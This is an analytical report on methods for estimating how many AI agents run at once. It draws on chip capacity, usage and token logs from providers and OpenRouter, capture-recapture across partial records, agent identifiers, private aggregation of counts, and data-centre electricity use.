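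If Li and Bye used Nvidia's reported figure of 57.5 agents per chip, their estimate of 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro implies a supply of about 33 million GB300-equivalents, with around 9.5 billion gigabytes of memory in total. For comparison, Nvidia had sold 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and these made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power at the time.

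Li and Bye say that nonstop agents running on the most capable closed models would work as many hours as about 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. A full-time employee works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so one nonstop agent works as many hours as 4.2 employees. The range is therefore about 33 million to 170 million agents, or between one and five per chip.

Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can replay sessions on those companies' models and count the chips used, so the frontier range is based on the cost of an agent-hour. The number of agents a chip serves is the hourly cost of owning and running it divided by the cost of the chip time one agent uses in an hour. SemiAnalysis puts the full cost of a GB300 at $2.65 an hour. At that rate, one to five agents per chip would mean an agent-hour costs an AI company about $0.50 to $2.65.

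The difficulty is that outsiders can see API prices but not the cost of serving a model. Li and Bye calculate the revenue that a fifth of the hardware would bring in at current API prices, which works out to roughly $45 to $90 per chip-hour. That is 17 to 35 times SemiAnalysis's figure for the cost of a chip-hour, so either list prices are far above the cost of serving a model or the assumed capacity is too high. An analyst who treated list prices as costs would estimate far fewer agents.

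The number of agents per chip affects the total more than any other input. An error of a third in the memory forecast would change the total by a third, but switching from the most demanding assumption for a frontier model to DeepSeek V4 Pro raises it 58-fold on the same hardware. Session length can matter almost as much. Epoch AI's range of 500 million to 20 billion tokens a second for Kimi K2.6, spread over those 3.4 million chips, comes to 4 to 168 sessions per chip at 35 tokens a second each.

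The table applies each of these values to 33 million chips.

| Model and conditions | Agents per chip | Agents on 33 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models, low estimate | 1 | 33 million |
| Kimi K2.6, long contexts | 4 | 140 million |
| Frontier models, high estimate | 5 | 170 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, AgentX sessions on B300 chips | 48 | 1.6 billion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, AA-AgentPerf sessions on a GB300 rack | 57.5 | 1.9 billion |
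| Kimi K2.6, short contexts | 168 | 5.5 billion |

The figures for Kimi count only sessions that are generating text at a given moment, so the number of agents in progress would be somewhat higher. But 5.5 billion is not realistic for agents that do long pieces of work, because it assumes contexts of only 8,000 tokens, which are more typical of a chatbot conversation than of a coding agent in the middle of a task.

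The estimates of chip numbers are also uncertain, though less so. Companies don't publish how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI divides the revenue of a company's chip business by an estimated average price. Nvidia also reported its H100 and H200 sales together, although the two chips have different amounts of memory. To separate them, Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve to six public data points on the switch from the H100 to the H200. Figures for 2027 are forecasts rather than estimates of past sales, and they depend on memory makers expanding production on schedule.

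Converting memory into GB300s also treats every gigabyte as equally useful. An H200 has about half the memory of a GB300, so it counts as half of one, but in the AA-AgentPerf results it serves only about a fortieth as many agents. Counting H200s by their memory would overstate their capacity for this model by a factor of roughly 20, though better tuning could narrow the gap. The error shrinks as newer chips make up more of the total. The method should instead understate the capacity of Vera Rubin chips, which Nvidia expects to improve on the GB300's results.

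### An index of inference performance

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) proposed an Inference Performance Index that takes into account a chip's arithmetic, memory and links to other chips. The index gives a chip's performance in GB300-equivalents, so an analyst can add up a mixed stock of chips and use the total as *H*. The conversion in Li and Bye's report, by contrast, needs only the amount of memory.

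Li combined the index with data on chip sales to get the 4.6-fold yearly growth in inference capacity. Capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold a year, so the average unit of arithmetic became almost 1.8 times as useful for agents each year. That would fit with racks of 72 linked chips with plenty of memory replacing servers of eight.

Two estimates made a year apart could therefore differ almost fivefold without any change in the model or in how people use it. Models that need less compute and better serving software would widen the gap, so a capacity estimate should include a date as well as a speed and a model.

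### Chips that would not be running agents

Li and Bye's totals are for hardware produced over three years, and much of it doesn't exist yet in December 2026. New computing capacity has been growing about 2.5 times a year, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. If chip production grew at that rate, 2027 would account for 64% of the three-year total. The share would be smaller if the memory supply grew more slowly, but it would still be large. Finished chips also need buildings and electricity, but Li and Bye don't deduct anything for construction delays, which is reasonable for an estimate of what the industry will have produced. The figures of 33 million and 1.9 billion are therefore not estimates of how many agents are running now, or even of how many could run now.

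Training is a more serious objection, because it will still take up computing power after construction catches up. The headline figures set the share *s* in the formula to 1, which leaves no computing power for training. When Li and Bye calculate revenue, they "conservatively" assume that 20% of computing power serves paying customers. The same share would reduce the number of agents to about 7 million to 34 million on frontier models, or 380 million on DeepSeek V4 Pro. But 20% is probably too low for counting agents, because AI companies' own staff also run agents that bring in no revenue.

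The estimates also depend on the choice of model. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, presents the 1.9 billion figure as an upper bound that assumes agents run on cheap models, not as a forecast. The frontier range assumes that every chip runs a frontier model, which is far from how chips are used now. Epoch AI finds that most of the world's AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier AI.

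In reality the chips will run a mixture of models, and the models that need less compute per agent will account for most of the agents. If a tenth of the 33 million chips ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, they could run 190 million agents, which is more than the high estimate for all 33 million chips running frontier models.

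## Counting agents from usage records

An analyst needs usage records to count the agents people are actually running. Each request to a model creates an entry in at least one company's log, usually with the time, account, model name and number of tokens. The analyst can use these logs to estimate how many agents were running at once, working from either sessions or tokens.

### Starts and durations

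Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961, relates the number of things in progress to how often they start and how long they last:

*N* = λ × *W*

For agents, λ is the number of sessions that start per hour and *W* is their average length in hours. If a million sessions start every hour and the average session lasts 12 minutes, or 0.2 hours, then 200,000 are running on average. This is because the sessions that start in an hour will run for a total of 200,000 agent-hours. If the number of open sessions is steady, agents also complete 200,000 agent-hours of running time every hour, so an average of 200,000 must be running at once.

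The law holds no matter how irregularly sessions start or how much their lengths vary. But *W* has to be measured using the same definition of a running agent as the count. With the five-minute cutoff, an overnight wait for a person's reply adds only five minutes to a session's length.

Twelve minutes is a realistic length for a coding session. vLLM, an open-source project whose software many operators use to serve models, reports a median of 43 turns for the sessions that SemiAnalysis released. At about 13 seconds of writing and 4 of waiting per turn, 43 turns take just over 12 minutes. Little's law uses the mean, though, and SemiAnalysis' full collection averaged about 400 requests a session, more than nine times that median. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of sessions, but a gap that large suggests that a few very long sessions pull the mean up.

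A few long sessions can make up much of the count. Suppose a million sessions start each hour, and 99% last six minutes while 1% last ten hours. The mean length is about 12 minutes. At any moment, the short sessions account for 99,000 running agents and the long ones for 100,000, so 1% of the sessions make up about half the count.

Long sessions are also easy to miss. An analyst who takes one hour of logs and keeps only the sessions that began and ended within it will find no ten-hour sessions. She will get a mean session length of six minutes and a total of about 100,000 agents, half the true number. With a full day of logs, she still misses ten of every 24 ten-hour sessions, because those that start after 2 p.m. finish the next day. An agent that has been running for a month might never appear in her sample. The standard correction in survival analysis is to keep the unfinished sessions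 and record each as having lasted at least as long as it has so far.

A company with its own logs can avoid the problem by counting the sessions in progress at a number of random moments. It should not use the lengths of those sessions in Little's law. A given ten-hour session is 100 times as likely to be in progress at a random moment as a given six-minute one, so the sessions counted last about five hours on average. Multiplying five hours by a million starts an hour would give 5 million agents instead of 200,000.

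Measurements of real agents are skewed in the same way. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, from February 2026, measured how long Claude Code works after a person's message before it stops. The median was about 45 seconds and hardly changed between October 2025 and January 2026, while the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to more than 45 minutes. These are not session lengths, because a session can contain many such stretches of work. Agents have improved a great deal since January, and the longest stretches are probably much longer now.

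### Why output tokens are the better base

Outsiders rarely get a count of sessions. AI companies do like to announce how many tokens they process, and the number of agents follows from the rate at which all of them together write text:

*N* = *R* / (*v* × *d*)

Here *R* is the total number of output tokens per second, *v* is one agent's output speed while it is generating, and *d* is the duty cycle. At 35 tokens a second and a duty cycle of 70%, an agent averages 24.5 output tokens a second over its session. If all agents together write a million tokens a second, about 41,000 of them are running.

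Most published totals combine input and output, which makes them a poor base for this calculation. Because an agent resends its history with every request, the same text enters the total again and again. If a session starts with *c* tokens of instructions and files, and each of its *n* turns adds *a* tokens to the history, the total input is

*I* = *nc* + *an*(*n* − 1)/2

If a session starts with 30,000 tokens and adds 2,000 per turn, it sends 12.9 million input tokens over 100 turns, although it contains only about 230,000 tokens of distinct text. Over 200 turns it sends 45.8 million, or 3.6 times as many, although the agent has written only about twice as much. A token total that includes input therefore rises when sessions get longer, even if the number of agents stays the same.

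Real traffic consists mostly of this repetition. OpenRouter is a company that passes requests to models from dozens of developers through a single API. According to its *Cache is Crucial* (2026), text that the model had already read and cached made up just under 90% of agents' tokens in September. Output, including reasoning, made up around 1%, compared with around 12% when people chatted with a model. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, published the figures for a 52-minute Codex session that used 32.5 million cached input tokens, 700,700 other input tokens and 148,000 output tokens. Output was therefore less than half a percent of the total. The agent averaged 47 output tokens a second, about twice the 24.5 assumed above.

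Output tokens have their own weaknesses. They include the model's hidden reasoning, which varies a lot between models, and an operator can raise *v* by upgrading its chips. If all agents wrote twice as fast and finished in half the time, *R* would stay the same while the number running at once fell by half, and an analyst still using last year's speed would miss the drop.

### Published token totals

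Google has published the largest totals. Tunguz's *One trillion tokens per day. Is that a lot?* quotes its figures of 480 trillion tokens a month in May 2025 and more than 980 trillion that July. By May 2026, according to Epoch AI, Google was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second, or about 3.1 quadrillion a month. Epoch AI guessed that about 130 million of the tokens processed each second were output. If agents had written all of that output, more than 5 million of them would have been running. But the total covers every Google product, and much of it is presumably the summaries above search results, so it gives almost no information about agents.

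OpenAI said in October 2025 that its API was handling 6 billion tokens a minute, or about 8.6 trillion a day. The figure excludes ChatGPT and is too old to use for late 2026. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View that all providers together handle 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or around 5 billion a second.

A total from inside one company is more useful, because more of it is likely to come from agents. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. Epoch AI assumed 25 input tokens for every output token. At that ratio, the models wrote about 890,000 tokens a second. If all of this came from agents averaging 24.5 tokens a second each, about 36,000 agents were running at once on average. If output was instead 1% of the total, as on OpenRouter, the estimate falls to about 9,400.

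OpenAI has published its coding agent's share of output tokens. vLLM reports that, as of June 2026, Codex generated 64% of the combined output tokens of Codex and ChatGPT among enterprise customers. If both products write at the same speed, these customers have 64 Codex instances writing for every 36 ChatGPT replies in progress. The share excludes consumers and developers who use the API, and nobody can convert it into a number of agents without the total token count.

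Customers also differ too much for an outsider to extrapolate from a few of them. *Agents burn 5x more tokens than humans as Zapier traffic drops* (PPC Land, 2026) reports OpenAI data showing that the heaviest tenth of enterprises had about eight times the output of the typical enterprise. Among technology and media companies, the heaviest tenth had almost twelve times the typical output.

### OpenRouter's split between agents and people

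In August 2026 Peter Walker, OpenRouter's head of data, published the most widely quoted comparison of token use by agents and people, with 7.3 trillion tokens for agents and 1.4 trillion for people. News reports repeated the ratio of about five to one but were less careful about the period the figures covered. *Agent Token Usage Surpasses Humans, OpenAI Releases In-House Chip Benchmarks* (2026) describes them as weekly amounts from a seven-day moving average ending August 10.

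The token counts must be daily rather than weekly. Agents' use had grown about fourteenfold since early February and humans' 2.8-fold, so each group was using roughly half a trillion tokens in February, or a trillion together. OpenRouter had already processed 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025. A trillion a week in February would mean its traffic had fallen by about 80%, while a trillion a day, or 7 trillion a week, fits steady growth. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, an analysis of the company's finances, puts its traffic in the summer of 2026 at about 250 trillion tokens a month, which is also roughly 8 trillion a day.

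Getting the period wrong also distorts other numbers. The article that calls the figures weekly says that one program, Hermes Agent, accounted for about 20% of agent traffic, because it used 1.5 trillion tokens in a week. Agents used about 51 trillion tokens that week, so the program's share was about 3%.

OpenRouter infers whether a customer is running agents from a month of activity on each API key, the password that the customer's software sends with its requests. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) describes a classifier that scores each key from 0 to 1 using seven signals, including how often the key calls tools, how quickly one request follows another and how many turns its conversations have. Keys that score 0.5 or more are "agentic", those below 0.25 are "human", and the rest are "mixed".

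The average conversation on an agentic key in October had 112 turns, while the average one on a human key had only 6. Agentic keys used a tool in 80% of requests, compared with 1% for human keys, and their median gap between requests was 8.5 seconds, compared with 47. These differences are partly circular, since OpenRouter sorts the keys by this sort of behavior. Keys also don't correspond one-to-one with agents. One key might belong to a start-up whose product runs thousands of agents for its customers, and a programmer might use the same key to chat in the morning and run agents in the afternoon.

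The agents' share of usage depends on the measure. In November, agentic keys accounted for 21% of requests, 54% of spending and 79% of tokens. If September's proportions also held in August, agents were producing about 73 billion output tokens a day that month, and models were producing about 168 billion for humans. Human use therefore still generated more than twice as much output as agents did, six months after the day agents supposedly overtook humans.

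### How many agents OpenRouter's traffic represents

OpenRouter's figures are detailed enough to try both methods on the same traffic. In the last full week of November 2026, OpenRouter processed 250 trillion tokens. At a 79% share, agents used about 198 trillion of them, or 327 million a second. If 1% of those tokens were output, the agents wrote 3.3 million tokens a second. If each agent wrote 24.5 tokens a second, an average of about 133,000 agents were running at once. At 47 tokens a second, the speed of Willison's Codex session, the average would be about 69,000.

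Little's law gives a lower figure. The average agentic request in October carried 86,200 tokens, so 198 trillion tokens a week is about 2.3 billion requests. At 112 requests per conversation, about 122,000 conversations start each hour. With 8.5 seconds between requests, each conversation lasts about 16 minutes. Multiplying the hourly rate by that duration would give about 32,000 agents running at once.

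The session-based estimate is probably too low, because 8.5 seconds is the median gap and the mean must be longer. If OpenRouter measures gaps for each key instead of each conversation, keys that run several agents at once would shorten the measured gaps and lower the estimate further. The token-based estimate may be too high, because many models on the platform probably write faster than 35 tokens a second. A range of 30,000 to 130,000 agents seems reasonable. Dividing all 327 million tokens a second by 24.5, without accounting for rereading, would wrongly give 13 million.

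The figure is also specific to one week. OpenRouter's traffic rose 37%, from 182 trillion tokens in the week of November 9 to 250 trillion two weeks later.

Scaling OpenRouter's traffic up to a world total requires knowing its share of global inference, and the published estimate may be out of date. SaaStr's *Agents just passed humans in token usage* reports an estimate by the company's chief operating officer, Chris Clark, that 28 trillion tokens a week was roughly 1% of global inference. That implies 2.8 quadrillion tokens a week worldwide, which is close to Exponential View's estimate. OpenRouter's weekly traffic has since grown almost ninefold, and nobody has published a new share. Its customers are also unusual in that they are mostly developers and make heavy use of open-weight models, those whose weights anyone can download. These models handled 78% of their tokens in the week of November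 23, but Tunguz, a venture capitalist who follows the platform's rankings, writes that they are still only a fraction of inference overall.

### Who can see which agents

Everyone with useful records has only part of them.

| Party | What it can count | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Sessions, tokens and timing for its own models | Agents that use other companies' models |
| Cloud host | Chips in use and how busy they are | How many sessions share a chip |
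| Router | Requests, tokens and tool calls across many companies' models | Requests sent directly to a provider |
| Tool operator | Visits by agents to its own website or service | Agents that never visit, and those that look like people |
| User's firm | Accounts, bills and programs on its own machines | Agents that staff run on personal accounts |

Model providers have the best records, and only a few providers are large. PPC Land reports that, according to France's competition authority, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84% of the global market for AI agents in May 2026. The authority used data from Sensor Tower, which measures app and website use, so the figure may leave out agents that run on companies' own servers. Even so, these three companies' logs would probably cover most commercial agents.

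Request metadata from a router is enough to estimate sessions and their lengths without reading anyone's messages. Buteau's *AI traffic is becoming workflow traffic* lists the metadata used in an earlier study of OpenRouter, including the timing of requests, the model, the token counts and whether the request involved tools. But Tunguz's *Model release exhaustion* points out that OpenRouter's figures exclude traffic on the AI companies' own APIs, which leans towards the most capable models.

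Agents also show up in website traffic. By June 2026, automated programs were making 57.5% of requests for web pages, according to Cloudflare figures cited by PPC Land. This percentage doesn't show how many agents are running, because many of these programs are simple search engine crawlers that don't use a model, and a single agent researching one question might open 50 pages. A list of individual sessions would be more useful, if a website could recognize them.

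Firms may not know about all of their own agents. In research by the security company LayerX, also cited by PPC Land, 47% of companies' AI conversations took place outside the companies' own controls. A survey of employers would miss many of these conversations.

### Combining partial lists

Adding the lists together would count many agents twice, since an agent that uses Claude to edit code on GitHub appears in Anthropic's logs and in GitHub's. The overlap is useful, however. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and later catching a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about a tenth of all the fish. This is capture-recapture, and epidemiologists use it with overlapping lists of patients. If one list has *n*₁ entries, another has *n*₂, and *m* appear on both, the estimated total is

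*N* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*

Suppose the main model providers together have 600,000 agents running at noon. A code-hosting site records 50,000 agents at the same moment, and 40,000 of them match sessions in the providers' logs. The logs then cover 80% of the agents on the site. If they also cover 80% of all agents, the total is 750,000, and 150,000 agents are running on models that the providers don't operate.

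The formula's weak point is its assumption that the lists are independent, meaning that agents outside the providers' logs are as likely to use the site as agents in them. In the example, one in 15 of the providers' agents uses the site. If only one in 30 of the others does, perhaps because firms that run their own models also keep their code on their own servers, then the 10,000 unmatched agents represent 300,000, and the true total is 900,000. With a third list, such as an online payment service's records, statisticians can estimate some of this dependence, but agents that could never appear on any list remain uncounted.

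The method only works with lists from different positions in the table, such as a provider's and a tool operator's. Anthropic's and OpenAI's logs, for example, hardly overlap because an agent that runs on Claude seldom also runs on GPT-6, so putting them into the formula would give a huge and meaningless total.

Counting agents from usage records requires a way to tell whether two entries refer to the same agent. At present the provider records a session number and the website records a network address, and nothing connects them.

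### Identifiers and registers

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, an identifier that others who deal with the instance could use to look up information about it. To help with counting, the agent's requests would have to include the identifier, so that the model provider and every website the agent visits would record the same one. A subagent's identifier could include that of the agent that started it, which would let an analyst count either instances or whole systems.

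The schemes now in use mostly identify something larger than a single running agent. Cloudflare and other companies support a standard called Web Bot Auth, in which an automated visitor signs its requests with a cryptographic key that a website can use to identify the company operating it. A site can learn that 10,000 requests came from ChatGPT's agent, but not whether ten sessions sent them or a thousand. Microsoft's Agent 365 is closer to a list of an organization's agents than to a record of which ones are running.

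A public register would have the same limitation unless it recorded activity. Registrations accumulate easily, as they did on Moltbook, so most entries in a large register would probably be dormant at any moment. To count concurrent agents, a register would need to record when each session starts and ends, and drop sessions that have been silent for five minutes. That means millions of updates an hour, which a payment network could handle easily but would be demanding for a government office. Owners would also have a reason not to register the agents that a regulator would most like to know about.

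If the purpose is only to count, though, nobody has to hold a central list of agents. The companies could report totals instead.

### Reporting totals in private

AI companies treat usage as a commercial secret, but cryptographic methods can add up their numbers without revealing them. Suppose three companies have 50,000, 30,000 and 20,000 agents running. Each splits its number into three random parts, some of them negative, that add up to the original. The largest company might choose 812,000, −340,000 and −422,000. It keeps one part and sends one to each of the others. Every company then adds up the three parts it holds and publishes the result. The published results sum to 100,000, yet no company has seen another's number. Employers in Boston have used a similar method to pool payroll data for research on the gender pay gap.

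The cryptography is easier than the other steps. The companies would first have to agree on what to count and when. A good rule would be for them all to count instances at the same few random moments each day, because counts taken on the hour would be inflated by agents that timers had just started. Agents that use two companies' models would be counted twice, so the companies would have to either accept a small double count or compare scrambled identifiers. An auditor would need to check some of the inputs, because the method hides each company's number and so would also hide a false one.

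Having so few large companies also makes it harder to keep each one's number secret. Each of the three can subtract its own number from the total and learn what its two rivals have together. If only two took part, each would learn the other's number exactly. Adding a little random noise to the published total doesn't help much, because a rival would be satisfied with an answer to the nearest 10%. Including many smaller providers, or publishing the total a few months late, would protect the numbers better.

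### Models on private hardware

All these methods depend on records kept by someone outside the user's firm. A firm that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers sends no requests to a model provider, a router or a cloud host. If its agents work only on internal files, no tool operator sees them either.

Nobody seems to have measured how many such agents there are. Open-weight models rose from 31% of tokens on OpenRouter in December 2025 to 78% in late November 2026, which shows that developers now find them good enough for agents. But those tokens come from companies that host the models and keep logs, so they are not missing from usage records. Closed models still account for nearly three quarters of the spending on OpenRouter, and the businesses that pay for them have presumably decided that free models are not good enough.

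Small hosting companies don't appear to account for the missing agents. EconoTimes' *Seven Crypto-Native AI Providers Processed 226 Billion Tokens a Day in October* (2026) covers seven little-known providers with roots in the cryptocurrency industry. Their combined traffic was less than 1% of what OpenRouter handled on an average day that autumn.

Private hardware could run far more agents than that without attracting much attention. In vLLM's tests on SemiAnalysis' coding sessions, two Nvidia B300 chips served 24 concurrent sessions of MiniMax M3, an open-weight model, for about $4.50 an hour. Twelve GB300 chips served 256 sessions of DeepSeek V4 Pro, or about 21 per chip. At that rate, 100,000 agents would need about 4,700 chips, or 0.14% of the GB200s and GB300s Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. One medium-sized data centre could therefore run as many agents as there are on OpenRouter,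 and the chip seller and the electricity supplier might be the only outsiders with any record of it.

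## Counting agents from electricity use

Agents that leave no usage records still need electricity. To get from a data centre's power to a number of agents, an analyst can multiply four quantities:

*N* = *P* × *c* × *s* × *m*

Here *P* is the power of the whole facility in megawatts, *c* is the share of it that reaches the AI chips, *s* is the share of the chips' power that goes to running agents, and *m* is the number of agents that a megawatt of chip power can support. Outsiders can estimate *P* from satellite images and permits, and *c* from the specifications of servers and cooling systems. Usually only the operator and its customers know *s*. Public tests give *m* for open-weight models, but not for closed ones.

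### From the building to its chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers estimate the power of AI data centres from outside. They look in satellite images for large cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. The generators usually burn diesel, so the owner normally needs an air-quality permit, and the application often gives their number and size.

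Cooling equipment is a good clue to electricity use because chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and their fans, then estimates how much heat they can remove. One building at Google's site in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-meter fans, which implies a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow stated in a permit implies almost the same figure. Misidentifying the equipment can make an estimate badly wrong. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. It now expects 80% of its estimates of computing equipment's power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

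Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Sites below 100 megawatts are easy to miss, and Amazon's standard buildings, which can each hold tens of thousands of chips, have no obvious cooling fans outside. Few outsiders can check the results. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that SemiAnalysis sells its satellite-based model privately, and that Epoch AI's public method doesn't explain in detail how to analyze the images.

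These methods give the power a site could use, not what it is using. The electricity supplier has meter readings, but large cloud companies rarely disclose this data because they consider it commercially sensitive, according to *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026).

Less than half of a typical site's power reaches the AI chips. Epoch AI assumes that a site's peak power is 1.2 times that of its computing equipment if one of the largest cloud companies runs it, and 1.4 times otherwise. The extra power goes mostly to cooling and power conversion. For many servers, Epoch AI also assumes that the computing equipment needs 1.74 times the rated power of the AI chips alone, because ordinary processors, memory and networking use power too. These factors give a *c* between 41% and 48%.

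Measurements give similar results. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that two Nvidia chips used 56% of their server's power during agentic coding, not counting power for cooling the building. Google found a higher share, with active AI chips using 58% of the energy of a typical Gemini prompt even when the total includes cooling and idle machines (cited in *TokWatt*, a database of published energy estimates; Bahi, 2026).

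### Agents per megawatt

AA-AgentPerf, the test that replays coding sessions at increasing loads, also measures the chips' power draw. Nvidia reports about 61,400 concurrent agents per megawatt on a GB300 rack and 2,600 on H200s when both serve DeepSeek V4 Pro at a minimum of 30 tokens a second. One gigawatt of chip power could therefore run about 61 million of these agents on the newer chips but only 2.6 million on the older ones. This 24-fold difference comes entirely from the hardware and its tuning.

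The difference per megawatt is smaller than the 41-fold difference per chip because a GB300 uses more electricity than an H200. Dividing the results per chip by those per megawatt gives about 940 watts for each GB300 and 540 for each H200. An agent accounts for about 16 watts of chip power on the GB300 system and 385 on the H200s.

The number of agents a megawatt can support also depends on the required speed. The news site Forkast reports 91,507 agents per megawatt on the GB300 system at a minimum of 20 tokens a second, about 50% more than at a minimum of 30.

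All these figures cover only the power used by the chips and their high-bandwidth memory. Artificial Analysis excludes ordinary processors, networking and cooling. If 41% to 48% of its power reaches the chips, a one-gigawatt building would support about 25 to 29 million agents on GB300s, or 1.1 to 1.2 million on H200s.

Even these numbers are somewhat high for a site whose power is estimated from satellite images. Epoch AI's factors use the chips' rated power, but the H200s in the test drew only about 540 of their rated 700 watts. Treating rated power as measured power would overstate the number of agents on H200s by about 30%.

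Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that Google's computing equipment there uses up to 237 megawatts. Dividing by 1.74 leaves about 136 megawatts for the chips. At the two rates from AA-AgentPerf, those chips could run between 350,000 and 8.4 million agents. But Google uses its own TPU chips, and Nvidia's results are a poor guide to them. Epoch AI also marks its identification of Google DeepMind as the user "speculative", and the images don't show how many of the chips run agents.

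### A gigawatt of frontier agents

No AI company has published the energy its agents use, so an estimate for a frontier model has to combine records of token use with guesses about the energy per token. Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, used Epoch AI's work on chatbot queries to estimate 1,950 watt-hours per million output tokens, 390 per million new input tokens and 39 per million tokens read from a cache.

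These figures give about 1.8 kilowatt-hours for Willison's 52-minute Codex session, which included 32.5 million cached tokens. The agent therefore used 2.1 kilowatts on average, roughly as much as an electric kettle. Bahi adds nothing for cooling when using Couch's estimates, so those estimates probably cover the whole building. At that rate, a building drawing one gigawatt would support about 470,000 agents.

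Cached tokens account for 69% of the energy in this calculation, but nobody outside the companies knows how much energy it takes to read one. Couch assumes it takes 10% of the energy needed to process a new input token. In The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather considers 1% to 25% plausible. Across that range, Willison's agent would have used 0.8 to 4.3 kilowatts, and a gigawatt would support 230,000 to 1.3 million such agents.

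Hausfather also analyzed eight weeks of his own Claude Code logs and estimated that about 14,000 model calls used 170 kilowatt-hours, or 12 watt-hours per call. If each call and the wait after it took 17 seconds, as in SemiAnalysis' median turn, an agent used about 2.6 kilowatts. This figure is probably too high because the average turn is longer than the median. Hausfather also had to rely on the same sort of outside estimates of energy per token, so the figure isn't an independent check.

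Li and Bye use costs to estimate that there are one to five frontier agents per GB300. At 940 watts a chip, that is 1.1 million to 5.3 million agents per gigawatt of chip power.

| Model and basis of the estimate | Agents per GW of chip power | Agents per GW for the whole building |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro on GB300s, measured | 61 million | 25–29 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro on H200s, measured | 2.6 million | 1.1–1.2 million |
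| Frontier model on GB300s, from costs | 1.1–5.3 million | 0.4–2.6 million |
| Frontier model, from Couch's energy per token | 1.0–1.2 million | 0.47 million |

The two frontier estimates overlap at the low end, but the one based on energy per token may be out of date. According to Hausfather, Nvidia's latest B300 chips use about a quarter as much energy per operation as H100s. If the energy per token fell in proportion, the figure of 470,000 would rise to about 1.9 million.

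Part of the gap between frontier models and DeepSeek V4 Pro arises because AA-AgentPerf's sessions are much shorter than those of heavy users. Epoch AI calculated that when the input to Kimi K2.6 grows from 25,000 to 128,000 tokens, the same chips produce only a twelfth as much output.

### Energy per task

Researchers have measured the energy used by complete agent tasks, but mostly by running one agent at a time. In *The Cost of Dynamic Reasoning*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025) gave agents questions that required combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. Running on two of Meta's Llama models, the agents used 23 to 348 watt-hours of chip energy per question, compared with 0.3 to 2.6 for an ordinary chatbot reply. Kim and colleagues calculated that at 348 watt-hours each, 71.4 million questions a day would require about a gigawatt.

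Luo and colleagues had an agent fix problems in public software, using a 27-billion-parameter model on two Nvidia workstation-class server chips. Each task used about 830 watt-hours of electricity, including what the rest of the server used. The chips drew an average of 785 watts to run a single agent. That is 48 times AA-AgentPerf's figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro on GB300s, even though DeepSeek V4 Pro is about 60 times larger.

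Most of that difference probably comes from the lack of batching and from keeping the whole server on while a single agent's tools run. When Luo and colleagues served many short chatbot requests at once on the same machine, it used 63 times less energy per output token. Those requests also had much shorter contexts, so batching doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, anyone who used Kim and colleagues' measurements to count agents in a commercial data centre would probably get far too few.

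Logs from real use come closer to commercial conditions, but their energy figures are estimates. Hausfather's median Claude Code session used about 600 watt-hours, and Couch's used 41. Much of the difference comes from the amount of work, since Hausfather's sessions involved more than a hundred model calls and around ten million tokens, compared with 24 calls and 592,000 tokens for Couch's. Bahi's reference value of 150 watt-hours for a delegated agent task comes from Hausfather's logs alone.

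The choice of model can also greatly affect energy use. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) found that one model used 6.4 times as much energy per run as another of similar size. *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026) found that compressing models' weights to four bits generally saved energy per token, but some compressed models needed so many extra tokens that they used up to 3.5 times as much energy per completed task.

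To estimate the number of agents from energy per task, an analyst also needs to know how long the tasks last. If each task uses 150 watt-hours, a gigawatt can support 6.7 million tasks an hour. By Little's law, that means about 560,000 agents are running at once if each task takes five minutes, or 6.7 million if each takes an hour and uses the same energy.

### What a power meter can show

Even a site's actual meter readings reveal little about how many agents share its chips, because power use levels off well before output does. In Luo and colleagues' chatbot test, raising the load from 1 to 16 requests a second increased the server's power use by only 16%, while its text output rose 3.7-fold.

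Vercellino and colleagues found much the same in a simulation of a one-megawatt inference site, based on measurements of servers with four H100s. When average utilization rose from 20% to 80%, requests answered rose 4.1-fold but power rose only 2.5-fold, partly because idle servers still draw about 12% of their rated power. A site can also be completely busy without reaching its rated power. The simulated inference site peaked at 80% of its rating, and a larger site for training and fine-tuning peaked at 73%.

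Changes in power use over time might at least help distinguish training from inference. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause together to exchange results. Vercellino and colleagues measured power ten times a second while 64 chips trained an image generator, and it swung between about 12 and 48 kilowatts. The swings were largest when the system tested the model by generating images, which alternated short bursts of intense calculation with quieter periods. Power use for public inference follows people's habits instead. In the simulation, it rose after 9 a.m., fell after 10 p.m. and was lower on weekends.

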